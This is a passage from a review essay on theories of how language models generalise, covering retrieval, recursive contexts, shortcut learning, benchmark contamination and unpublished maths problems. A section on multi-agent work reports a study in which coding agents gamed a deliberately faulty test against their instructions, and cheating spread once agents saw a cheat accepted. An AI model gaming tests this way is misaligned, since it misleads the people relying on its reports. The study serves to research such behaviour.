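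In this model, retrieval and other tools provide a signal that is correct about the hidden state with probability γ, between 1/2 and 1. If the prompt makes state A 90% likely but the true state is B, a signal for B with γ = 0.95 changes the odds of A to B from 9 : 1 to 0.45 : 0.95, so the predictor gives B a probability of 68%. Averaged over both states, the signal reduces uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.17. It has no effect when γ = 1/2 and removes all uncertainty when γ = 1.

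*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) describes the same limit for whole tasks, using the mutual information between the prompt and the task the user has in mind. If there are eight equally likely tasks, a prompt must convey three bits to identify the right one. When users write the same prompt for different tasks, a model cannot tell which one the user wants, however well it performs each of them.

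A theory can therefore split an agent's error into a part due to missing information and a part due to poor use of the information it has. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem makes a similar division for in-context learning. But an agent can choose to reduce the first part by asking a question or opening a file, whereas Corielli's model takes the signal as given.

### Storing facts and looking them up

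Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare how many weights a model needs to store facts with how many it needs to look them up. A network with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each possible database needs a different setting. So to store the facts, P must be at least the number of bits needed to specify them divided by b.

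Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers on facts about invented people. Each person had a birthplace, a birth date, an address and an occupation, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values respectively, which makes 31.2 bits per person. Other experiments suggest that networks can store about two bits per weight. At that rate, a network would need about 16 weights per person, or 16 billion for a billion people. The small transformers needed about 33 weights per person, so they stored close to one bit per weight. They needed fewer weights when the facts were correlated, because correlated facts are easier to compress.

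Looking up facts requires no such growth. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that recognises which attribute a question is about, copies the person's name into a database query, and copies the result into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people.

Whether training found this solution depended on the amount of data. Below about 1,000 facts, models memorised the database's contents even though they had access to it, and on a new database they did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. Above that number, they learned to write queries that also worked on unseen databases. Memorising was presumably easier when there was little to memorise. The theorems concern what a network can represent, so they do not predict where the change occurs.

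A model may be unable to use a fact even when the fact is stored in its weights or given in its prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) examines models that can complete a sentence stating a fact but fail when the request has the form of a list. In one test on capital cities, accuracy in the list form was zero. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal state raised it to 92%, although the vector was built from prompts that contained no information about capitals. The facts were therefore already in the weights, but the list form had failed to activate them. For facts in the prompt, *RecaLLM* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly copied a value from a table 80.6% of the time when asked directly, but only 40.7% of the time after a stretch of reasoning, even when the researchers supplied the right key and the beginning of the entry.

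Stored knowledge also affects how many lookups a model needs. Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, treat answering a multi-step question as a search through a graph in which the model already knows some of the connections. They find that far fewer lookups are enough once the model's knowledge passes a threshold. Learned knowledge is therefore useful even when a tool can supply every fact, because it shortens the search. This fits the account of learning as time saved.

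### Choosing what the model sees

A long run of tool calls fills the text with old commands, results and abandoned attempts. The program that runs the agent has to decide how much of this the model reads. Yang and colleagues, who stated the description-length bound used earlier, have the most complete theory of how this choice affects generalisation.

They define an observation function Π as a rule that turns the complete text x into the visible text Π(x), from which the model predicts the next token. Applying the rule twice must give the same result as applying it once, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). In an ordinary chain of thought, the rule leaves the text unchanged. Other rules show the model only the most recent tokens, a summary, or a set of retrieved passages.

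The paper studies a recursive model. When the model meets a subproblem, it writes it between two special tokens, and the program running the model starts a fresh context containing only that subproblem. The same network works on it there, opening further contexts if needed, and returns an answer. The program adds the answer to the parent context and removes the intermediate steps. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with arithmetic modulo 10, the model opens a context for square(double(2)), which opens another for double(2). That one returns 4, the context above it returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the outer context adds 1 to get 7. At each point, the model sees only the context it is working in.

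One benefit of recursion is that no single context has to be long. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a recursive model can carry out any computation of T steps with contexts that hold the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. For a trillion steps, the logarithm is about 40. A model that keeps one sequence and summarises it from time to time must fit its working memory in the window, and no other single-sequence method can do better. However, recursion may require extremely deep nesting of contexts, and the model may solve the same subproblem many times. Recursion also does not shorten the input, so it does not by itself help to find one sentence in a long document.

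### In distribution, seeing everything costs little

The question for generalisation is whether hiding text from a model helps even when there is room for all of it. Yang and colleagues compare two learners trained on the same runs to predict the same next tokens. One reads the complete text, and the other reads only the active context.

Within the training distribution, the theory predicts only a small difference between the recursive model and a transformer that sees everything. The transformer can use the special tokens to work out which context is active, ignore the rest, and apply the same rule as the recursive model. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of weights by at most a constant. The description-length bound therefore grows by at most a constant factor, apart from a small added term. If the imitation needed three times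 as many bits, the error bound would roughly triple, and three times as much data would bring it back down.

The experimental results matched this. On new expressions from the training distribution, the recursive model needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the model that read everything caught up and became nearly perfectly accurate.

### Why a shortcut must depend on the surroundings

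More than one rule can fit the data, and the bound does not determine which one a learner picks. Suppose that in every training run, the answer to some subproblem happens to equal a value that an earlier call returned. The rule "copy that value" fits the data and may be much shorter than a rule for evaluating expressions. A learner that sees the whole text and prefers short descriptions will choose it. The recursive model cannot choose it, because the value is not in its active context.

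A rule is invariant if changing a training text outside its visible part, Π(x), never changes the rule's prediction. An invariant rule that fits the training data is correct on every text whose visible part occurred in training, even outside the training distribution, because the rest of the text can be anything. Every rule that reads only Π(x) is invariant.

Yang and colleagues prove that a shortcut cannot be invariant. Let g be the shortest rule on visible texts that fits the training data, and let f be a rule on complete texts that also fits them and has a strictly shorter description than g. The proof is by contradiction:

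1. Suppose that f is invariant, and take any training text x.
2. The visible part Π(x) is itself a text, and its own visible part is again Π(x). By invariance, f must give the same answer on Π(x) as on x. That answer is correct, because f fits the training data.
3. So f is correct on the visible part of every training text, which makes it one of the rules among which g was the shortest.
4. Then g cannot be longer than f, which contradicts the assumption.

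The proof also shows that, for at least one training text x, the shortcut rule f answers correctly on the whole of x but incorrectly on Π(x). The learner therefore solves a subproblem in its original context during training but gets it wrong when it appears alone. In the example, it fails because there is no longer a value to copy.

The theorem assumes that a shorter rule exists, but does not show that one exists in any given dataset. It also suggests a remedy, which is to include every subproblem in the training data by itself as well as in context. Any rule that fits such data must also work on the visible parts, so it cannot be shorter than g. The learner might still choose a different rule that depends on the surroundings, but the preference for short descriptions would no longer force it to.

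### The expression-evaluation experiment

Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, on runs of up to 595 tokens, and tested them on longer runs.

| Length of run, relative to the training limit | Active context only | Complete text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
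| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing one of ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the model that read everything had almost entirely lost the ability at twice the training length. The recursive model became less accurate only on the longest runs, where some of its individual contexts were also longer than any in training.

These figures alone do not prove that shortcuts caused the failure, because transformers often fail on long inputs for other reasons, such as unfamiliar positions. Yang and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the training data. In one dataset, a value from deep in the computation always equalled the final answer in training but not in the test. The model given the complete text scored 100% on data like the training set but 7% on the test, where it answered with the planted value in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model scored 87.3% on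 the test. In another dataset, the answer in training depended on whether its token fell at an even or odd position. There, the model given the complete text scored 9.7% and the recursive model scored 99.7%. Across six such datasets, the model given the complete text followed the shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases.

The second experiment is convincing evidence for the mechanism, but it does not measure how common such shortcuts are in ordinary training data. The researchers chose signals that were hidden from the recursive model. All the tasks were synthetic, the networks were tiny by current standards, and the data already marked where each subproblem began and ended. The guarantee also covers only subproblems that occurred in training. A new proof would contain many new subproblems, and the model would have to divide the proof into subproblems itself.

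Hiding too much text can make some answers impossible to determine. In Corielli's model, an isolated context works only if the answer depends on nothing outside it. If a programmer agreed on a naming convention earlier in the conversation, a fresh context that contains only "write the next function" creates a sufficiency gap. Because showing too much text allows shortcuts, a theory of agents would need a way to find the smallest visible text that is still sufficient for the task. So far the researchers have chosen that text by hand.

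### Memory in changing environments

For an agent, the missing information is often about the environment. The same command may work on one computer system and fail on another that looks identical at first. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that does well on both systems must remember which one it is using.

Suppose a corridor leads to a junction that looks the same in two environments. The goal is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and a wrong turn loses the agent one point. An agent within 0.1 points of the best possible score in each environment can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time. It therefore turns left at least 90% of the time in one environment and at most 10% in the other. Since the view is identical, this difference must come from the agent's memory, so the probability distributions over what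 it remembers must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The general theorem adds corrections for delayed rewards and for environments where the agent does not always reach the junction.

They also prove that a memory good enough to predict the results of sufficiently varied goals can be used to reconstruct approximately how the environment responds to each action. For a language model with fixed weights, the memory consists of the visible text and any files it can open. If the observation function drops the only clue about which system the agent is working on, the agent cannot perform reliably well. The theorems cover what a memory must contain but not how an agent learns to keep that information, and they assume that the environment's rules do not change during a task.

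### Errors that compound

An agent's mistakes can also change the environment. A model can correct a slip in its chain of thought, but it may not be able to restore a file it deleted by mistake. Suppose an agent errs once in a thousand steps and each error affects only that step. Over 100 steps, it takes 0.1 wrong steps on average. If its first error instead leaves it in a situation where every later step is wrong, the average is about 5 and grows with the square of the number of steps.

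*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* distinguishes this accumulation of errors from a problem that arises earlier, in training. The correct preceding tokens in the training text can reveal the next one. A model can then fit the data without learning to plan, and fail even on problems from the training distribution. Both a transformer and Mamba failed on a small planning task designed to show this. The copying shortcut in the expression experiment has a similar origin, since the model relied on text that would be missing or uninformative at test time.

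Zhang and colleagues' bound on chains of thought does not help here, because it requires later steps to respond smoothly to changes in earlier ones, and a file system does not respond smoothly to changes. A bound for agents would need some measure of how often the agent notices an error and whether it can still undo it.

### Other agents

When agents work together, each one's output becomes part of what the others read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effects of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Their instructions prohibited code that singles out particular tests and required them to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway.

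In most experiments, the agents used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then read the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

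The behaviour also carried over to new tasks, within limits. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents received a different problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

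No weights changed in any of these experiments, so the differences came only from what the agents read. Vaid suggests that the label worked as permission and that the agents also learned from the record how to pass the test. In-context learning would produce this second effect without changing the agents' aims. The weaker carry-over to fresh agents fits the theory of separate contexts, because the new agent never saw the original cheat. But fully isolating agents to prevent this carry-over would also stop them from building on each other's work, which is the reason for using a team.

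Classical guarantees fail here because the agents' results are not independent. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time would estimate a cheating rate of 7% and miss the 94%, however many agents they tested. A theory would have to describe who reads whose work and how each example changes the next agent's behaviour. It would also have to explain differences between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it followed the rule in all 84 cases and reported the faulty test. Vaid thinks its training may partly explain this, but the experiments did not test which part of the training was responsible.

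## How to test a proposed theory, and whether one is possible

A theorem about generalisation can be correct and still explain little about language models. Its assumptions may fit only a toy network, or its conclusion may hold equally for a network that has memorised noise. Five tests help to judge a proposed theory, and no theory yet passes all of them.

### Random labels and equal loss

Networks can fit random labels perfectly, although they then do no better than guessing on new inputs. Whatever a theory uses to explain success on real data should therefore be missing when the labels are random. VC dimension fails this test because it has the same value in both cases. Description length passes because a rule that fits real labels can be shorter than a table of random ones. Passing is not enough, however, because the error on new inputs also differs between the two cases but doesn't explain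 why networks generalise.

Two models that have the same test loss but behave differently elsewhere are harder to separate. In the expression-evaluation experiment, the recursive model and the model that read the complete text were equally accurate near the training length, but only the recursive model stayed accurate on longer runs. Description-length bounds don't separate these models, because the bounds for the two differ by at most a constant factor. The theory of shortcuts does better because it identifies which model can learn a rule that depends on irrelevant text, and planting such text confirmed this.

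Flatness also distinguished between networks of equal loss in the experiments with artificial grammars. But in the LessWrong post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the field suspects that flatness is only a proxy for some more basic property of the solution. The earlier two-weight model supports this suspicion, since its curvature can grow fiftyfold while the function it computes stays the same.

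### Predicting a number

Theorists can often adjust a theory until it fits results they already know, so a better test is to predict a number before the experiment. Simon and colleagues give an example about batch size. If we treat training on small batches as a continuous path with random noise, the path should stay nearly the same when batch size and learning rate both double and the number of steps halves. For Adam, a similar argument implies that a batch four times as large needs a learning rate only twice as large. Engineers already used the first rule, so deriving it was weaker evidence than a new prediction would have been.

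These rules are about training, not new problems. Predicting a scaling exponent would be more impressive, because that single number depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm, as the LessWrong post points out. Cagnetta and colleagues came close for two small corpora, but they had to estimate one of their two inputs from the losses of trained networks.

### The model people use

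The first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for language models covered only networks trained in compressed form, which performed poorly. Later bounds cover models good enough to use, but they apply to next-token prediction, not to the answer a model reaches after post-training, a long chain of thought and several tool calls.

A theory can also be exact for a network that nobody uses. In 2017 and 2018, theorists worked out how infinitely wide networks train if the output of N hidden units is scaled by 1/√N. Each weight then moves by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, and the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features. This theory, the neural tangent kernel, led to convergence proofs and generalisation bounds. But ordinary networks change their features as they train, and small ones can outperform the corresponding kernel. Scaling by 1/N instead lets the features change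 even at infinite width, and work on that limit led to μP.

### Searching open training data

The last test is whether the theory covers tasks that are absent from the training data. If the corpus is open, one can search it to check that they are absent. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text so that a search for an exact string takes seconds. They cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the corpus.

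| Benchmark | Text up to 2020 | Text up to 2022 | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In the corpus that ends in 2022, 83% of the contaminated items appeared word for word with the correct answer. The middle column is high partly because that corpus was selected from a decade of web pages, while the last column covers a single crawl.

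Developers can remove the matches they find. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports removing 197,149 matches but acknowledges that its method misses paraphrased and translated items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also accepts similar words and changed numbers. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test items, and this search found 36 more.

Even this misses training examples that share a problem's solution but not its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for such semantic duplicates. They compared vectors that represent the meaning of each text, then had a language model judge the closest pairs. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in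 CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then measured the effect on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. For half of the 250 puzzles, they added four semantic duplicates of each puzzle to a training set of 10,000 examples, close to the natural rate they had estimated for MBPP. After training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the puzzles than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. So a high score on held-out items from a familiar benchmark may only show that the model has learned that kind of puzzle.

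Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a related benchmark. If only the score on the original benchmark rises, the improvement is probably narrow. Their comparison for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark. For MBPP, the duplicates also raised accuracy on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, so the improvement is not always narrow.

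### When the training data are secret

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, so they look for signs of memorisation in the models' answers. One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. The rest of the question does not determine the option's exact wording, so a correct guess suggests the model has seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks.

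Another method, CoDeC, needs the model's token probabilities. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that adding examples to the prompt usually makes a model more confident about unfamiliar data but less confident about memorised data, because the examples disrupt recall. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

Contamination estimates are hard to interpret. On a tax-law test, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) puts contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 94.9%, and 30% for GPT-4.1, which scored 85.7%. Contamination could explain the difference in scores, but the newer model may also be better at tax law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. A check that finds no contamination therefore does not prove that a task was absent from the training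 data.

### New problems

A counting argument can sometimes show, without access to the training data, that almost all of a test's possible problems were absent from it. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even if each of 15 trillion training tokens were a multiplication of a different pair, the model would have seen fewer than one pair in five million. This argument can be used for tests that a program generates, but it shows only that the individual problems were absent, not that the method for solving them was.

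*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics. A model that has seen three questions of one type may still have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only have to complete a familiar pattern. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that training on generated problems can greatly raise scores without showing whether the model learned to reason or found a shortcut. For *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), researchers wrote rules like those of an invented language, basing some on letter pairs that are very rare in English. This makes the rules themselves less likely to be in the training data.

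Mathematicians can also supply problems they have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten of these in *First Proof* in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) prepared a second set for *First Proof Second Batch*. They told contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system that might store them. They also dropped two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Nature called this the first formally graded test with research-level problems that were not in the training data.

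Four AI systems attempted the ten problems, and about 30 mathematicians graded the solutions. Between them, the systems solved seven problems with at most minor errors, and the best single system solved six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. These were the public models of June 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had published for a similar problem, in some cases keeping even the labels in the diagrams. On another problem, about random processes, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. None of these solutions was in the training data, but the geometry solutions were much closer to known work.

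Ten hand-picked problems are too few to estimate a success rate. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to GPT models in up to three rounds. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these, which covers about 105 of the 200 conjectures, but no experts checked them. Roughly 60% of the counterexamples that passed in the first two rounds were ones that a specialist would routinely try. Some relied on careless wording in the conjecture. One of these was the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture's author had probably meant to exclude.

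A random sample like this is a better test of a theory than a list of successes because it also includes the failures. With a measure of how far each conjecture is from the training text, a theorist could predict beforehand which ones a model will settle. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers can now train for almost any test distribution they can describe, and that generalisation is a matter of degree. If so, a theory should predict how success declines with distance instead of dividing problems into "seen" and "unseen".

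### Learning mechanics

Theorists disagree about whether any theory could pass such tests. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, and call it "learning mechanics". Like much of physics, it would describe average behaviour and overall quantities such as the loss. It would not guarantee anything about the worst case or follow every weight. They want the theory to be:

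- fundamental: it starts from the equations of training and eventually derives any assumptions it makes along the way;
- mathematical: its statements are quantitative and unambiguous;
- predictive: simple, repeatable measurements can confirm it;
- comprehensive: it covers training, internal representations and final weights together, but leaves out unnecessary detail;
- intuitive: it gives simple insight, even at the cost of technical sophistication;
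- useful: it reduces trial and error, helps people design datasets and supports work on AI safety;
- humble: it makes clear where it stops working.

They expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. On this view, a contrived model with low loss that cannot learn in context is not a counterexample if ordinary training never produces it.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory is possible, partly because researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss during training, which few other sciences can match. Different networks also often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many systems behave alike, the explanation may depend only on what they have in common. But they acknowledge that the similarity of networks' internal representations depends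 heavily on how one measures it.

They also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that today's networks are recent and that major sciences took decades to develop. They agree that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but point out that theories of single parts, such as learning rates, are already useful. Another objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. They answer that several levels of study are necessary, much as physics, biology and psychology all contribute to understanding people.

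Others object that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect progress to come from scientists working with AI, and add that overseeing AI systems requires a theory people can understand. OpenAI's mathematical results make the case for collaboration less convincing, since most of them came from a single prompt. However, the problems behind those results were stated exactly, whereas a theory of generalisation still lacks some of its basic definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete way to test whether AI can produce useful definitions.

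### How useful the theory has been

*Quick Paper Review*, another LessWrong post, makes a stronger case that some theory is possible than that a useful one is. It argues that researchers have mostly used learning mechanics to explain results they already knew, and that the main practical success is in scaling settings such as the learning rate, as μP does. The reviewer thinks even μP could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. The review adds that learning mechanics does not aim to identify the algorithms a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing a model.

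A few days later the reviewer partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the older papers, the reviewer saw μP as the product of a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, rather than as one person's isolated success. But the reviewer still thought the field was far from explaining why large networks generalise, why certain architectures work or which features a network learns.

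One reader suggested that singular learning theory already explains why large networks generalise. Others replied that it describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. One of them added that a theory can show how very large models are able to generalise without explaining why they do.

### A theory of data or a theory of learning

A commenter on the first review draws a different conclusion from the lack of practical results. If sophisticated theories of learning still explain little about the best language models, the missing part is probably a theory of data. The commenter compares this with neuroscience, where understanding single neurons shows how much of the brain's complexity must lie in their organisation. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how a theorist could work this out from only a function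 that returns the loss on each task. Without a measure of how similar tasks are, a theory cannot predict which skills will carry over to which tasks.

The reviewer answered that the no-free-lunch theorems show generalisation also depends on the learner's inductive bias, since a rock will not generalise however much data it gets. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of learning had been.

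Simon and colleagues want both theories, and the evidence supports them. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent depends on the statistics of text, but only for networks that learn quickly enough. Adam and plain gradient descent can also reach different rules from identical data. The theory of data is probably less developed. *thoughts on learning mechanics* reports no satisfying one and names single-index models as the closest attempt. In these models, the output is g(w · x), so it depends on the input x only through one weighted sum. Even if x has 1,000 components, a learner needs only the weights w and the function g. This explains exactly why some data are easy to learn, but it is very far from explaining text.

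### Three kinds of theory

Part of the disagreement arises because people expect different things from a theory.

| Kind of theory | Example | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | Compression bounds | How large can the error be under the stated assumptions? | Why training meets the assumptions |
| Average-case prediction | Scaling laws, μP | What will a typical training run produce? | Whether one model will fail on one input |
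| Account of mechanisms | The short program for copying text | What algorithm does this network use, and where does it fail? | Why training found that algorithm |

For several important properties, a worst-case guarantee covering every model with a low test loss is impossible, because counterexamples exist. This does not rule out an average-case theory, which only has to describe the models that training usually produces. A developer could use such a theory to estimate how much more data to buy, but not to determine whether a particular model is safe to put in charge of a file system.

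That would take an account of mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to give one by identifying the features and algorithms inside trained networks, but Simon and colleagues describe this work as still largely qualitative. They hope learning mechanics can make interpretability's assumptions precise, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of internal vectors.

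The kinds of theory can also support each other. If researchers establish that a network copies text with the short program that Zhou and colleagues described, they can prove that it copies correctly at every length for which the program's steps work, as long as no token repeats. They can also predict errors when tokens do repeat. An average-case theory would predict how often training produces such a network.
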